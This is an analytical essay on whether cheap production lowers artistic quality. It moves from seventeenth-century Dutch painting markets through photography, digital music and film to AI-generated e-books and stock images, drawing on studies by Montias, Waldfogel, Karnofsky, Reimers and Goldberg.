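The boom ended in the last third of the century. One cause was the French invasion of 1672, which badly hurt the Dutch economy. Another was that paintings last. If 1,000 households in a town each bought one picture a year, they would own 30,000 after thirty years. If they then decided they had enough, and 1% of the pictures wore out each year, they would need only 300 new ones a year. Painters would lose 70% of their sales though nobody had stopped liking paintings. They would also have to compete with second-hand pictures sold at auction.

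Prices partly support this account. The average valuation of a Van Goyen fell to 13.7 guilders between 1660 and 1700, and the notes to *Jan van Goyen* record a growing number of valuations of three to six guilders over the decades. But a simple glut should have lowered both painters' prices, and Poelenburch's rose after 1660, so taste was changing as well.

This decline could partly be a delayed effect of abundance, as a defender of the scarcity argument might say, because falling sales probably discouraged young people from becoming painters. But the delay was long, since the cheap imports arrived in 1608 and Vermeer was still painting in the 1670s. The decline also came from lost income rather than from a fall in standards caused by making pictures quickly.

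### The pictures nobody kept

Most Dutch paintings were unlike the ones in museums. In *Everywhere illustrious histories that are a dime a dozen*, Jager (2015) studied the stock of Dammeroen, Doeck and Meijeringh, three dealers with cheap shops on the same short stretch of canal in Amsterdam. They sold many history paintings, which show scenes from the Bible, mythology or ancient history. Art theorists considered this the highest kind of painting, and art historians had generally assumed that only the elite bought it. In the notes, Jager adds a fourth cheap shop, which belonged to Johannes Croon and Elisabeth Hoomis. At the top of the market, Gerrit Uylenburgh dealt in Rembrandts and Italian masters.

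| Dealer | Date of record | Paintings in stock | Average value in guilders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dammeroen | 1646 | 213 | Under 2.6 |
| Croon and Hoomis | 1664 | Over 350 | About 3.75 |
| Doeck | 1667 | 576 | Probably under 4 |
| Meijeringh | 1687 | 488 | Not recorded, probably similar |
| Uylenburgh | 1675 | 176 | 136 |

The figures for Dammeroen and Doeck are auction proceeds divided by the number of paintings. Those proceeds included sales of other goods, so the true averages were lower. Jager infers Meijeringh's price level from the painters whose work he stocked and from his bidding at the sale of Doeck's shop.

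The lists from Doeck and Meijeringh name 83 painters. Jager found no trace of 29 of them in the biographies, household inventories or modern surveys she checked, but those 29 painted about half of the attributed works. Two of them, Leendert de Laeff and Barend Slordt, worked in the attics above the shops. Doeck had 64 pictures by de Laeff, and Meijeringh had 69 by Slordt.

Montias estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 paintings once hung in Delft, a town of about 25,000 people. Almost all the cheap ones are gone, and hardly anyone today has seen a De Laeff. People threw cheap paintings out when they got dirty or went out of fashion, and few were by painters famous enough to make them worth keeping. Even in the 1660s, when Delft inventories named painters most often, they did so for only about 15% of pictures.

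A made-up example shows how much this can distort our view. Suppose a town had 50,000 paintings, of which 1,000 were excellent. Half of the excellent ones survive, but only one in 500 of the rest. A visitor to the town's museum sees 500 excellent pictures and 98 ordinary ones. She would conclude that about five in six of the town's paintings were excellent, when only one in fifty were.

Survivorship bias this strong makes the usual comparison between old and new art close to worthless. A fair comparison would set this week's output against everything in Doeck's shop, including the work of the attic painters. We could also compare the best with the best, but we would have to wait until later generations had sorted our work as thoroughly as the old work has been sorted.

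The bias inflates the average quality of past art, but it can't account for a painter as good as Vermeer. If anything, we underestimate how many excellent pictures the Dutch made, because some must have perished with the rest. Good painters were also overlooked. Vermeer's name had almost vanished by the end of the eighteenth century, partly because so few of his pictures had circulated. Meindert Hobbema, whose landscapes now hang in major museums, appears among the painters stocked by these dealers in cheap pictures, and the main eighteenth-century biographers of Dutch artists left him out. The surviving pictures therefore support the claim that the Republic produced exceptional work alongside a great deal of cheap work, but not that its typical painting was better than a typical picture today.

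### When a machine made the portrait

Van Goyen saved time but still had to know how to paint. Photography became public in 1839 with the daguerreotype, a unique image on a silvered plate. People who wanted a likeness could now get one from someone who couldn't draw.

Painters of portrait miniatures suffered most. These small likenesses, often in watercolour on ivory, were worn or sent to relatives. By an often-repeated count, the Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London showed about 300 miniatures in 1830 and 33 in 1870. The British census counted 51 photographers in 1851 and more than 2,500 in 1861. Exhibition numbers are a poor measure of employment, and the Academy's taste may have changed, but a fall of almost nine-tenths is hard to explain without photography.

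Photography did the most damage to painters whose customers were paying mainly for a likeness, and many miniaturists changed trades. The German critic Walter Benjamin claimed that most of them had become professional photographers by 1840, which is surely too early, since the process was only a year old and a sitter had to keep still for minutes. But many eventually did, and others found work colouring photographs by hand. Full-size portraits held up better among the rich, who also wanted size, colour and some flattery. At the end of the century John Singer Sargent could charge around a thousand guineas for one.

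People often say that photography also helped painting. In this account, once a machine could record appearances, painters gave up on accuracy and turned to light, colour and personal impression, which led to Impressionism. Some evidence supports this. The Impressionists knew photographers, and held their first exhibition in 1874 in the former studio of one of them, Nadar. Edgar Degas took photographs himself and cut figures off at the edge of the canvas, as snapshots do, although the Japanese prints he collected do the same.

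But loose, quick painting that leaves the brushwork visible is much older than the camera. Montias points out a striking parallel between Van Goyen's method and that of Thomas Couture, who taught Édouard Manet. Academic painters in France made a sketch, let it dry, and then worked it up to a smooth finish. Couture told his pupils to treat the sketch as the fundamental stage and do any further work while the paint was still wet. The early Impressionists painted in much the same way. Van Goyen had developed a similar method two centuries earlier, when he faced competition from other painters but not from machines.

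Detailed painting kept its buyers for at least several decades after photography arrived, so photography hadn't made accuracy worthless. Ernest Meissonier, who painted soldiers and horses in minute detail, was among the best-paid artists in Europe while the Impressionists were struggling to sell. The Impressionists were best known for landscapes in bright colour, which the monochrome photographs of the 1870s couldn't reproduce. Portable tubes of paint, railways to the countryside and dealers willing to sell work the official Salon had rejected also helped Impressionism. Photography probably made some painters less interested in exact description, but the evidence doesn't support giving it the main credit for the movement.

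Photography's clearer contribution was a new art, made partly by people who would never have become painters. Julia Margaret Cameron was 48 and had no professional training when her daughter gave her a camera in 1863. Museums now count her portraits among the finest of the nineteenth century. But photography also took most of the miniature painters' trade within a generation, and we can't know what the best of them would have made.

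## Recorded music and film after cheap digital production

The evidence on Dutch and Victorian painters is mostly inventories and guesswork, but for popular music we have sales records, radio logs and decades of critics' lists. We also have something close to an experiment. In 1999 Napster, a free program, let people copy music from each other over the internet. Over the next decade people stopped paying for much of the music they heard, just as recording and releasing it became cheap. If the scarcity argument is right, music should have got worse, because labels no longer kept weak songs out and there was less income to fund good ones.

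### Less money and more songs

American revenue from recorded music grew for most of the twentieth century. After 1999 it fell by more than half, adjusted for inflation (Waldfogel, 2017, *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books*). Economists argued for years about how much of the fall was due to piracy, which is hard to measure because the songs people copy most are also the ones they buy most. Most researchers now blame piracy for most of the loss. By the time Apple opened its download store, four years after Napster appeared, many listeners were used to paying nothing.

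Digital tools lowered costs further. Launching a new artist's album in the traditional way cost about $1 million, by a record-industry estimate, but a musician could make a passable recording with a cheap microphone and a home computer, then put a song on iTunes for about $10.

Counts of new music releases differ, but all show a large increase. MusicBrainz, a database maintained by volunteers, lists about 50,000 new songs from 1988 and almost 350,000 from 2007, though some of that growth may only reflect that volunteers are keener to enter recent music. The sales tracker Nielsen counted 35,000 new albums in 2000 and 100,000 in 2010, according to *Digitization and the Quality and Quantity of New Music, Books, and Movies* (Waldfogel, 2015), a set of conference slides. Spotify added nearly a million songs in 2017, according to *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product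 and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022).

### Comparing 1970 with 2005

To find out whether the music got worse, Waldfogel needed a measure that didn't just reflect the taste of the moment. He built three.

One measure uses critics' retrospective lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums. Albums on such a list had to meet roughly the same standard whatever year they came out, so the number from each year is a rough guide to how much outstanding music that year produced. Waldfogel combined 88 lists from the United States, England, Canada and Ireland, covering more than 16,000 works, according to NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012), a summary of his paper. Some of these lists cover only one decade, so fewer than 88 can be used to compare the years before and after Napster.

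The other two measures use radio play and sales. Waldfogel explained the method in a column for VoxEU. People play and buy a song less as it gets older, so he first works out how quickly this normally happens. Then he checks whether music from a particular year, which he calls a vintage, does better than its age would predict. The equation is

ln *s* = *a*(age) + *q*(vintage) + error

Here *s* is the share of a year's airplay or sales that goes to music of one vintage, *a* is the normal effect of age, and *q* is the appeal of the vintage. Suppose one-year-old music usually gets 10% of airplay and two-year-old music gets 8%. If the music of 2006 gets 12% in 2007 and 9.6% in 2008, it is 20% above the norm at both ages, so the 2006 vintage gets a higher *q*.

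The airplay data cover American radio from 2004 to 2008 and include songs from as far back as 1960. The sales data run from 1970 to 2010 and come from Gold and Platinum certifications, which the American record industry awards for sales of 500,000 and a million copies.

| Index | Before Napster | After 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critics' lists | Rose until 1970, fell through the 1980s, recovered in the early 1990s, then fell again | Flat |
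| Airplay | Rose until 1970, then fell and stayed low, with a small bump in the mid-1990s | Rose sharply, to levels last seen in the 1970s |
| Sales | Fell during the 1970s, then stayed roughly flat | Rose sharply |

None of the three indices fell after Napster. Waldfogel adds that the critics' index had been falling in the late 1990s, so its levelling off is, if anything, a relative improvement. This reading is generous, because the decline might have stopped without Napster.

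The rise in the airplay index is uncertain because it depends partly on very recent music. By 2008 the music of 2006 was only two years old, so nobody could know how well it would last. The method assumes that music from every year ages at the same rate. If listeners had started moving on to new songs faster, recent music would take a larger share of airplay while it was young, and the index would rise even if the music were no better. The sales index covers four decades of buyers, so it doesn't depend on the taste of any one decade, but it has the same problem with the newest music.

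Both usage indices also measure the appeal of a year's music as a whole, so a year with three times as many songs could score higher without any one song being better. This matters less for the sales index, which counts only albums that sell at least half a million copies. The sales index is therefore decent evidence that the supply of hits held up.

Popular music also peaked at or near 1970 on all three indices, when recording was expensive, and proponents of the scarcity argument could fairly cite this. But the decline that followed came while recording was still expensive, labels still chose what to release, and the industry was still growing. Napster and home studios therefore can't explain why the music of 1985 was less appealing than the music of 1970.

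### Who made the successful records

A flat or rising index doesn't show that cheap production was the cause, since the major labels may just have had a good decade. Waldfogel therefore looked at whether the successful records came from people the old system would have turned away, again using independent labels as a rough proxy for them.

As late as 2000, the major labels had about 90% of sales. Between 2000 and 2010, the independents' share of the top-selling albums grew from about 12% to 35%. One example is Arcade Fire's *The Suburbs*, released by the independent label Merge. It never made *Billboard*'s airplay chart, but it sold more than half a million copies and won the Grammy for best album in 2011. This fits the selection model. It also fits Aguiar and Waldfogel's finding that the new songs cheap production made possible were worth far more to buyers than they would have been if labels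 could perfectly predict which songs would succeed.

The argument is weakest where it uses independent artists as a stand-in for artists who could not have released a record without cheap production. A major-label contract was worth less once the label's revenue had halved, so some bands that would have signed with a major label in 1995 may have stayed independent in 2008. Their success would raise the independents' share even though they would have made records anyway. Nobody has separated these bands from the ones that would never have released a record, and Arcade Fire could belong to either group.

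The critics' lists give another reason to doubt that there was a golden age. In the VoxEU column, Waldfogel says that independent labels also account for a growing share of the music critics admire. If the total amount of acclaimed music stayed flat while that share grew, the major labels must have released less of it. By this measure, the independents only replaced good music that the majors had stopped supplying, though even that is remarkable for an industry that had lost so much of its income.

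### Film and the cheap camera

Film is a cleaner test of cheap production because its revenue didn't collapse. In 2017 dollars, the American film and video industry took $85.8 billion in 2002 and $88.6 billion in 2017, while sound recording fell from $20.9 billion to $13.5 billion. (These Census figures start three years after Napster, so they miss the first part of the fall in music.)

Waldfogel (2015) reports in *Cinematic Explosion* that a professional film camera had cost roughly $250,000, but by 2008 a $2,000 camera could shoot high-definition video of professional quality. The actor and director Ed Burns made *Newlyweds* (2011) for $9,000. Cheaper cameras made little difference to the major studios, which spent around $100 million per film, mostly on other things.

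The number of American feature films listed on IMDb rose from about 500 in 1990 to 1,200 in 2000 and nearly 3,000 in 2010. The growth came from outside the major studios, which kept releasing between 150 and 250 films a year. IMDb may list recent films more thoroughly than old ones, so Waldfogel also checked submissions to the Sundance Film Festival, which charges an entry fee. They rose from 1,285 in 2004 to 2,021 in 2008, which suggests that much of the growth was real. Of the roughly 6,000 American films made in 2010, including documentaries, only 534 reached a cinema, and about twice as many were on Amazon or Netflix three years later.

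Cheap cameras also changed what kinds of film people made. Action films fell from a quarter of all films in 1980 to 11% in 2012, while dramas rose from 18% to 30%, probably because a conversation costs less to film than a car chase. Among the 200 most popular films of each year, the mix hardly changed.

Waldfogel counts a film as independent if none of eight major studios produced it. On that definition, independents took about 20% of cinema revenue until 2005 and over 40% in 2012. Their share of the weekly top 20 DVDs rose from 20% in 2000 to 50% in 2012. But the definition also covers expensive films, whose success is not evidence of the effect of cheap cameras. *The Hunger Games* (2012), which cost about $80 million, would count because Lionsgate wasn't on the list of majors.

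To measure quality, he used the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which scores films from 0 to 100 and lists the top 100 of each year. He compared years by counting the films that scored 87 or more. He chose 87 because it was the highest score of any year's hundredth film, so every film with that score or higher must be on its year's list. There were about 35 such films a year between 1993 and 1999. The number doubled between 1999 and 2003, averaged about 80 after that, and reached 100 in 2012.

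Most of the improvement in the critics' count came too early to be the result of cheap production. The number of films began to climb steeply only around 2003, and the $2,000 camera came later still. Independents' share of the best-reviewed films follows the same pattern. It was about a third in the 1980s and rose from 40% to about 80% during the 1990s, but stayed between 80% and 85% in the following decade, while production boomed. Rotten Tomatoes opened only in 1998, so reviews of earlier films were added later, and the jump around 2000 may partly reflect the site's growth. Its score is also just the percentage of critics who gave a film a good review, so a film that every critic quite liked gets 100, and one that half thought a masterpiece and half loathed gets 50.

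Waldfogel also applied the vintage method to film, using 82,517 television listings from 2009 to 2013. Adjusted for age, films from 2000 appeared on television about 170% more than films from 1990. The index peaked with films from 2006 and then fell, but stayed above its level before the mid-1990s. In his slides, Waldfogel calls this a "mixed result" because the years of fastest growth showed no visible gain. Broadcasters also choose films partly on price, so even a continued rise would have been weak evidence of higher quality.

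The evidence for film is weaker than the "golden age" in the 2017 paper's title suggests. Independent films did take a growing share of the audience at about the right time. But the number of very well-reviewed films rose mostly before the boom, and afterwards it grew much more slowly than the total number of films.

Television fits the selection model better. The number of new American series grew from about 100 in 2000 to more than 250 a year. Waldfogel analysed viewers' ratings of 13,439 series that premiered between 1970 and 2015, and found that the ratings became more spread out over time, while those of each year's top 25 rose sharply. Professional critics' scores for the top 25 also rose from 2000. We would expect this from more attempts with a wide spread of quality. However, the number of series grew largely because new channels and streaming services made room for more of them,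 and many of the best were expensive to make.

### Acclaimed works per head

If the number of albums nearly triples while the amount of acclaimed music stays flat, it is natural to ask why there isn't more good music. In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks a similar question about the whole history of art and science. The world now has many times more people than in Beethoven's day, and far more of them are healthy, literate and have access to an instrument. Karnofsky wonders why nobody since has a reputation to match Beethoven's.

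He took his long-run data from the book *Human Accomplishment*, which ranks about 4,000 figures by how much space reference works give them. Unlike the book's author, he treats this as a measure of critical acclaim rather than true merit. The number of acclaimed artists, writers and composers rose between 1400 and 1950. The number per head was roughly level, though perhaps 50% higher between 1450 and 1650 than afterwards. Neither series shows a clear decline.

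The decline appears only when he divides by what he calls the effective population, the people with enough education and health to have a realistic chance of making great work. This is the number he is least sure of. Cold Takes' *Supplement for "Where's today's Beethoven?"* explains how he estimated it from literacy, urbanisation, extreme poverty and university degrees, with a good deal of judgement where these disagreed. In the version he used for the modern charts, the educated share can grow by up to 2% a year. At that rate it multiplies by 2.7 in fifty years. If a country produced ten acclaimed novels a year throughout, its output per effective head would fall by 63%, even with no population growth.

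For recent decades, Karnofsky used rankings of the top 1,000 films, the top 1,000 albums, and the top 100 television shows and video games. Even without adjustment, acclaimed films and albums become less common in the later decades, while acclaimed television shows and games become more common. With the adjustment, each form tends to fall after its first big peak. Karnofsky says he doesn't particularly stand behind the adjusted charts. He also doubts some of the unadjusted ones, including the one that shows great films declining since before 1970.

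The supplement also ranks countries by acclaimed figures per million people in each half-century. Apart from ancient Greece, the Netherlands between 1600 and 1649 has the highest score, at 5.4 per million. This is weak evidence that the cheap picture market produced more acclaimed artists, because the score rests on only 23 people, and the five most acclaimed include Descartes, a French philosopher, and Rubens and Van Dyck, painters from Antwerp.

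### Golden ages, bad taste and mining

Karnofsky considers three explanations for the decline. Past societies may have been better at producing great work (the "golden age" hypothesis), critics may be biased towards the past ("bad taste"), or good ideas may get harder to find as people use up the easy ones ("innovation as mining"). The scarcity argument is a version of the golden-age hypothesis in which high costs made past societies better at producing great work. Karnofsky gives the golden-age hypothesis little weight because he has heard no convincing account of what earlier cultures did better, and because the adjusted decline is too smooth to look like the rise and fall of particular cultures.

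Karnofsky favours the "mining" explanation, in which good ideas get harder to find as earlier ones are used up. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, he argues that this happens in art because audiences, and especially critics, value originality. They mark a work down if it resembles something they already know, so every great work leaves a little less room for the next one. A film that copied *Star Wars* and improved on it technically would still disappoint people who had seen *Star Wars*. On this view, early composers had an advantage because less music had been written before them, and the price of paper and instruments was irrelevant.

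The mining explanation also fits the dates better than cheap production does, because the adjusted decline runs through the nineteenth century, long before anyone could record a song at home.

In *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, Karnofsky admits that the case for bad taste is stronger than he first allowed. He had already charted rankings of the greatest baseball and basketball players in the same way. Those lists favour the past too, though he has little doubt that the standard of play has risen a lot in both sports. If experts overrate the past in sport, where fans can watch the old games, they could easily do the same with albums.

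Nostalgia may partly explain why critics favor older music. *Rolling Stone*'s 2004 and 2021 rankings of the 500 best songs both put the peak decades in the past, but the 2021 list is shifted forward by about seven years. That looks like a new generation of critics voting for the songs of its own youth, although the 2021 voters also had 17 more years of music to choose from, which would move the list forward even without nostalgia. In film, by contrast, the average release date of the top ten in *Sight and Sound*'s once-a-decade critics' poll has stayed around 1945.

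The fixed length of these lists causes a different distortion, since dividing 1,000 places by a growing population will tend to show a decline. Recent years could take places from older ones, but only if critics had watched recent films as thoroughly. Vadim A., one of Karnofsky's readers, argues that critics can't keep up as output grows. If the number of serious books goes from 100 a year to 10,000, critics don't read a hundred times as many. They discuss a few of those that get early attention, and perhaps one or two become famous. This already happens in music, where the review site Metacritic covers about 1,000 albums a year, 1% of the number Nielsen counted in 2010.

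Karnofsky replies that crowding can't be the whole story. Even if critics have room for only a few works, the winners now come from a much larger field, so the very top works should be more acclaimed than ever, and they aren't. This is a good argument about quality but a weaker one about acclaim. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 works is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. But the gap between the best work and the second best shrinks from about 0.36 to 0.25. The winner is better and stands out less. If critics save their highest praise for artists who tower over their rivals, as another reader suggested, a larger field could produce better music and fewer Beethovens. (With a distribution that has more extreme values than a bell curve, the gap could grow instead, and Karnofsky says he doesn't know which way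 it goes.)

### Fewer hits per attempt

Waldfogel and Karnofsky seem to disagree mostly because Waldfogel looks at the total amount of good work produced in a year, while Karnofsky divides that amount by the number of people who might have produced it. The total can hold steady or even grow while the amount per person falls.

Average quality per work can also fall. If the critics' index stayed flat while the number of albums rose from 35,000 to 100,000, an album from the end of the decade was only about a third as likely to win acclaim as one from the beginning. That supports Beato's complaint about mediocre songs filling the market, at least for anyone choosing at random, but not the claim that there was less good music to find.

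Critics found about as much good music as before, while listeners and buyers found more. Karnofsky expects the same split in his own data, and guesses that the modern era would look extremely productive if we went by popular opinion instead of critics' opinion. The critics may be right that the extra albums included no great ones, or they may never have heard the great ones. We can't tell which from their lists, because the lists would leave out any great album the critics hadn't heard.

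In either case, cheap production didn't raise the amount of acclaimed work in proportion to output. Shulman's "way more great music" is therefore a stronger claim than the critics' lists support. But the period is stronger evidence against the scarcity argument, which implies a fall. None of the three indices went down, even though American recorded music lost more than half its revenue and much of its filter.

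## Books, images and film since generative tools

Generative tools good enough to write a book or make a saleable picture have been widely available only since about late 2022, whereas musicians had used cheap recording for a decade before anyone could measure its effect on the supply of hits. The best evidence on generative tools so far comes from Amazon's e-book shop and a large marketplace for stock images.

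### Three times as many e-books

About 100,000 new English-language e-books appeared on Amazon each month between 2020 and mid-2022, and over 300,000 a month were appearing by late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026, revised in May), Reimers and Waldfogel examine whether readers wanted the additional books.

They drew pages of Amazon's search results at random to get up to 160 titles a month in each of 30 categories. This gave them 331,360 e-books, which they weighted to represent the roughly ten million released between 2020 and 2025. To follow individual authors over time, they also collected all 479,650 e-books released since 2008 in eight small subcategories, such as world history and "romantasy".

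Researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 sampled books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted a book as an AI book if Pangram flagged any part of the preview. The detected share was close to zero before 2023, which suggests that Pangram rarely flags human prose. The share then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. These figures also fit the growth in releases. If all the growth since 2022 had come from AI, 58% of the books released in 2025 would contain AI text, and Pangram found it in 53%.

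A detector can find AI prose, but not a plot or an outline that came from a chatbot. In an April 2025 survey that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% of 1,229 authors said they used AI to assist with their work. Yet only about a tenth of the recent books by established authors in the eight subcategories contained AI text. Many of the books classified as human in this research probably had some help from AI, so the research mostly measures the effect of using AI to write the text.

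Much of the growth also has little to do with art. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books rose ninefold, sports and outdoors nearly sevenfold, and self-help fivefold. Romance tripled, but literature and fiction grew by only about 30%. There is no sign of a surge outside Amazon. The number of new ISBNs, the codes publishers use to identify books, fell between 2023 and 2024.

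### More books in the middle, no change at the top

Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's success by how many ratings it had received. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they counted each book's ratings twice, two months apart, to see how fast books of different ages gain them. They then estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after its release. Ratings are a reasonable guide to sales. In an older set of Amazon e-books, the correlation between the logarithms of ratings and sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months. But the figures for late 2025 are long extrapolations from very few ratings.

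Average use per book was stable until 2022 and then fell. In a category where releases doubled, the typical book got about a third fewer ratings than it would have otherwise. AI books got 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings and worse sales ranks, even though they were cheaper on average.

The results are better when books are compared at the same rank. In their January 2026 draft, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the 100 most-used new books in each category and month did no better or worse than before, while the next thousand did better. In the May revision, they found no clear change in the top 200 and gains below that. Beyond rank 600, when releases doubled, books at the same rank received about 2.3 times as many ratings. Few of these books sell much, however. In the January draft, they estimated that the median book ranked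 100th sells 686 copies over five years, and the median book ranked 1,000th sells 57.

The top 200 books in each of 30 categories every month add up to 72,000 a year, which must include nearly every new e-book that became popular. In terms of the selection model, AI books vary enough in appeal to improve the middle of the market, but they haven't yet produced enough big successes to show up at the top. Publicity may be part of the reason. A best-seller usually needs reviews, advertising or an existing readership, and a first-time author using a chatbot may have none of these, however good the book is.

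### Who writes with AI

AI books could be unpopular because AI writes badly or because weaker writers are more inclined to use it. Reimers and Waldfogel found a lot of evidence for the second explanation. More than 40% of books by writers who first published in 2023 or later contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by established authors. Among established authors, those whose earlier books had done worst used AI most.

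Among 2025 releases in the eight subcategories, books with AI text got 78% fewer ratings than other books. Between books by the same author, the gap was only 29%, so differences between authors who use AI and those who don't explain more than 60% of the overall gap.

Even the 29% may not be entirely due to AI prose, because an author might use a chatbot for a hurried sequel but write the book she cares about without one. People may also stop early when they use AI. In an experiment with professional illustrators, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025, *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*) found that AI sped up the early gains in quality but made further effort less worthwhile. Many illustrators chose to save time and accept a worse final picture.

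The overall gap between AI books and others narrowed from 89% in 2023 to 78% in 2025. The gap between AI and other books by the same author also narrowed, from 35% to 29%, though that change could be due to chance. Reimers and Waldfogel found no clear sign that authors do better as they publish more AI books, so they attribute the narrowing to better models.

Newcomers added mostly lower-ranked books. In the January draft, authors who started after 2022 were less likely than earlier newcomers to have a book in the monthly top 500, and much more likely to have one outside it. Thirty-six authors who started in 2024 or 2025 had already released at least 50 books each in the eight subcategories. One of them had released 456 books, which had 37 ratings in total.

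Established writers published more after 2023. Some of the increase came from AI, but Reimers and Waldfogel report in their latest revision that established writers' output without AI stayed stable. There is little sign here that AI-generated books had driven experienced writers out by the end of 2025.

### Why the estimated benefit shrank

In their January draft, Reimers and Waldfogel projected that AI could eventually raise the consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. By May they estimated a 7% increase for 2025, and in the abstract of the latest revision they say only that surplus rose modestly. They changed both the question and the data between drafts.

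In January, Reimers and Waldfogel compared two hypothetical worlds, one where all books came from the same process as those of 2020–2022 and one where they came from the process of 2023–2025. With equal numbers of books, readers in the second world would be 13% worse off, because the average book was less appealing. They would be 24% better off if the second world had twice as many books as the first, and 53% better off if it had three times as many.

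The simulation of larger numbers of books drew titles at random from everything released in 2023–2025, including best-sellers written without AI. Tripling the number of books therefore roughly tripled the number of human-written hits in the simulation, which didn't happen in the real market. The AI detector later showed that the number of new books without AI text stayed between about 1.2 and 1.5 million a year, close to the 2022 total of 1.3 million. Nearly all the growth was in books with AI text, which are much less popular.

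The May revision instead compared all the books released in a year with only those that had no detected AI. It used the same kind of demand model as Aguiar and Waldfogel's study of music, with a σ of 0.443, so books are somewhat less close substitutes for each other than songs were. In this model, the gain depends mainly on the AI books' share of total use, *a*:

gain ≈ 1 / (1 − *a*)^(1 − σ) − 1

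Working backwards from the published gains gives the last column of this table.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Gain in consumer surplus | Implied share of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.4% | about 1% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 3.3% | about 6% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 7.2% | about 12% |

AI books made up more than half of the titles released in 2025 but only about an eighth of use. The average book without AI text was about eight times as popular as the average AI book. The gain to readers from AI books is smaller than their share of use because many of those readers would have happily read something else.

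The 7% figure compares only books released in 2025, so it ignores the millions of older books that readers could choose instead. It also assumes that none of the AI books would have existed without AI, although some of their authors would surely have written something. The model treats unwanted books as harmless because readers can ignore them without effort, so the estimated gain was bound to be positive and only its size is informative. In practice people waste time on bad books, and this loss may be large when half the new titles are AI books.

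### Popular books and good books

The latest revision also replaces "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which better describes what the ratings measure. In the May version, Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as "whatever induces people to buy books". That includes a low price, a fashionable subject and an attractive cover, so a cheap guide to Lisbon can get more ratings than a good first novel.

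Reimers and Waldfogel note that commercial success differs from cultural importance, but think the lack of any effect at the top hints at a limit to what AI can do for elite culture. That inference is weak because the most admired novel of 2025 may not have been among the 200 most-rated novels in its month, and a chatbot could help someone write a best-seller that no critic would praise.

Sales and originality can diverge widely in popular genre fiction. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Paramveer Dhillon and colleagues, examines 14,419 randomly chosen self-published novels and other genre e-books published between January 2023 and March 2026, using the full text of each book rather than a preview, along with daily sales estimates. Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing*, a summary for MIT, that books with more than 25% AI text made up 20%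 of the titles and 12% of unit sales. The sample and measure are different here, but AI books again have a much smaller share of sales than of titles.

Some books with substantial AI text sold very well. One sold more than 80,000 copies and brought in $643,000 in a year. Eight others, all connected with one top author, brought in a total of $1.7 million in a year. Among the 50 best-selling books, those with substantial AI text drew about 45% of their text from rare expressions that already appeared in other books, such as a stomach "flip-flopping like a fish out of water". Many readers evidently don't mind this, but critics who value originality probably would.

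The most prolific AI authors do less well per book. Krass describes Coral Hart, who published 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, or 250 per novel. Selling 250 copies might still be a decent return on a novel that took very little time to write.

The same research is less reassuring about existing authors than the Amazon-wide study. Revenue per book fell in most genres. Books without AI text lost the most in genres where AI was common, especially where many books were in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets people try another book at no extra cost. Writers may have chosen to use AI in genres that were changing anyway, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the losses. The losses are compatible with the finding that established authors publish more, since an author can release more books and earn less from each.

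Krass also reports that the total catalogue grew 38-fold over the period while quarterly sales grew only sevenfold. The catalogue started almost empty because it excluded everything published before 2023. Sales per title would have fallen even without AI, since most books sell best when they are new and the catalogue was filling up with older ones.

### An image market with a control group

Comparing books before and after 2022 can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes. The stock-image marketplace offers a better test, because it let AI pictures into some of its markets and kept them out of others. Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license, such as a photo of a woman filling her car for an article on petrol prices.

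Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest platforms, which has almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 the platform announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them. It did not allow AI-generated "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news, mainly because of copyright. Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists under 1,841 narrow search terms, and treated each term as a small market. In 395 of these markets, such as "Starbucks", nearly all the images showed brands, so AI images were not allowed.

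Their method is called difference in differences:

effect = (change in open markets) − (change in closed markets)

If a recession cut sales by 10% everywhere, the subtraction would remove that drop. The remainder is the estimated effect of allowing AI, provided the two sets of markets would otherwise have moved together, as they had fairly closely before the announcement.

Goldberg presented revised figures in a talk at Northwestern University, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

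| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 paper | 2026 revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |
| Quality of new images | +1% to +2% | +10% |

(The 2025 paper's introduction gives increases of 78% for images and 39% for sales, and Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, repeats them. They are logarithmic coefficients, which the table converts into ordinary percentages.)

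The estimated effects changed considerably in size between versions, but not in direction. The 2026 figures imply that for every 100 images sold before, about 182 sold afterwards, 72 of them made without AI. AI images therefore accounted for about 110 sales, of which roughly 28 replaced sales of other images and the rest were additional. These sums are rough because the figures are averages over many small markets.

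Buyers gained because they had more images to choose from at the same price. Someone who needs a picture of road rage for an article wants one that fits the article and that nobody else has used. She is more likely to find one among twice as many new pictures, and the platform charges the same for almost every image.

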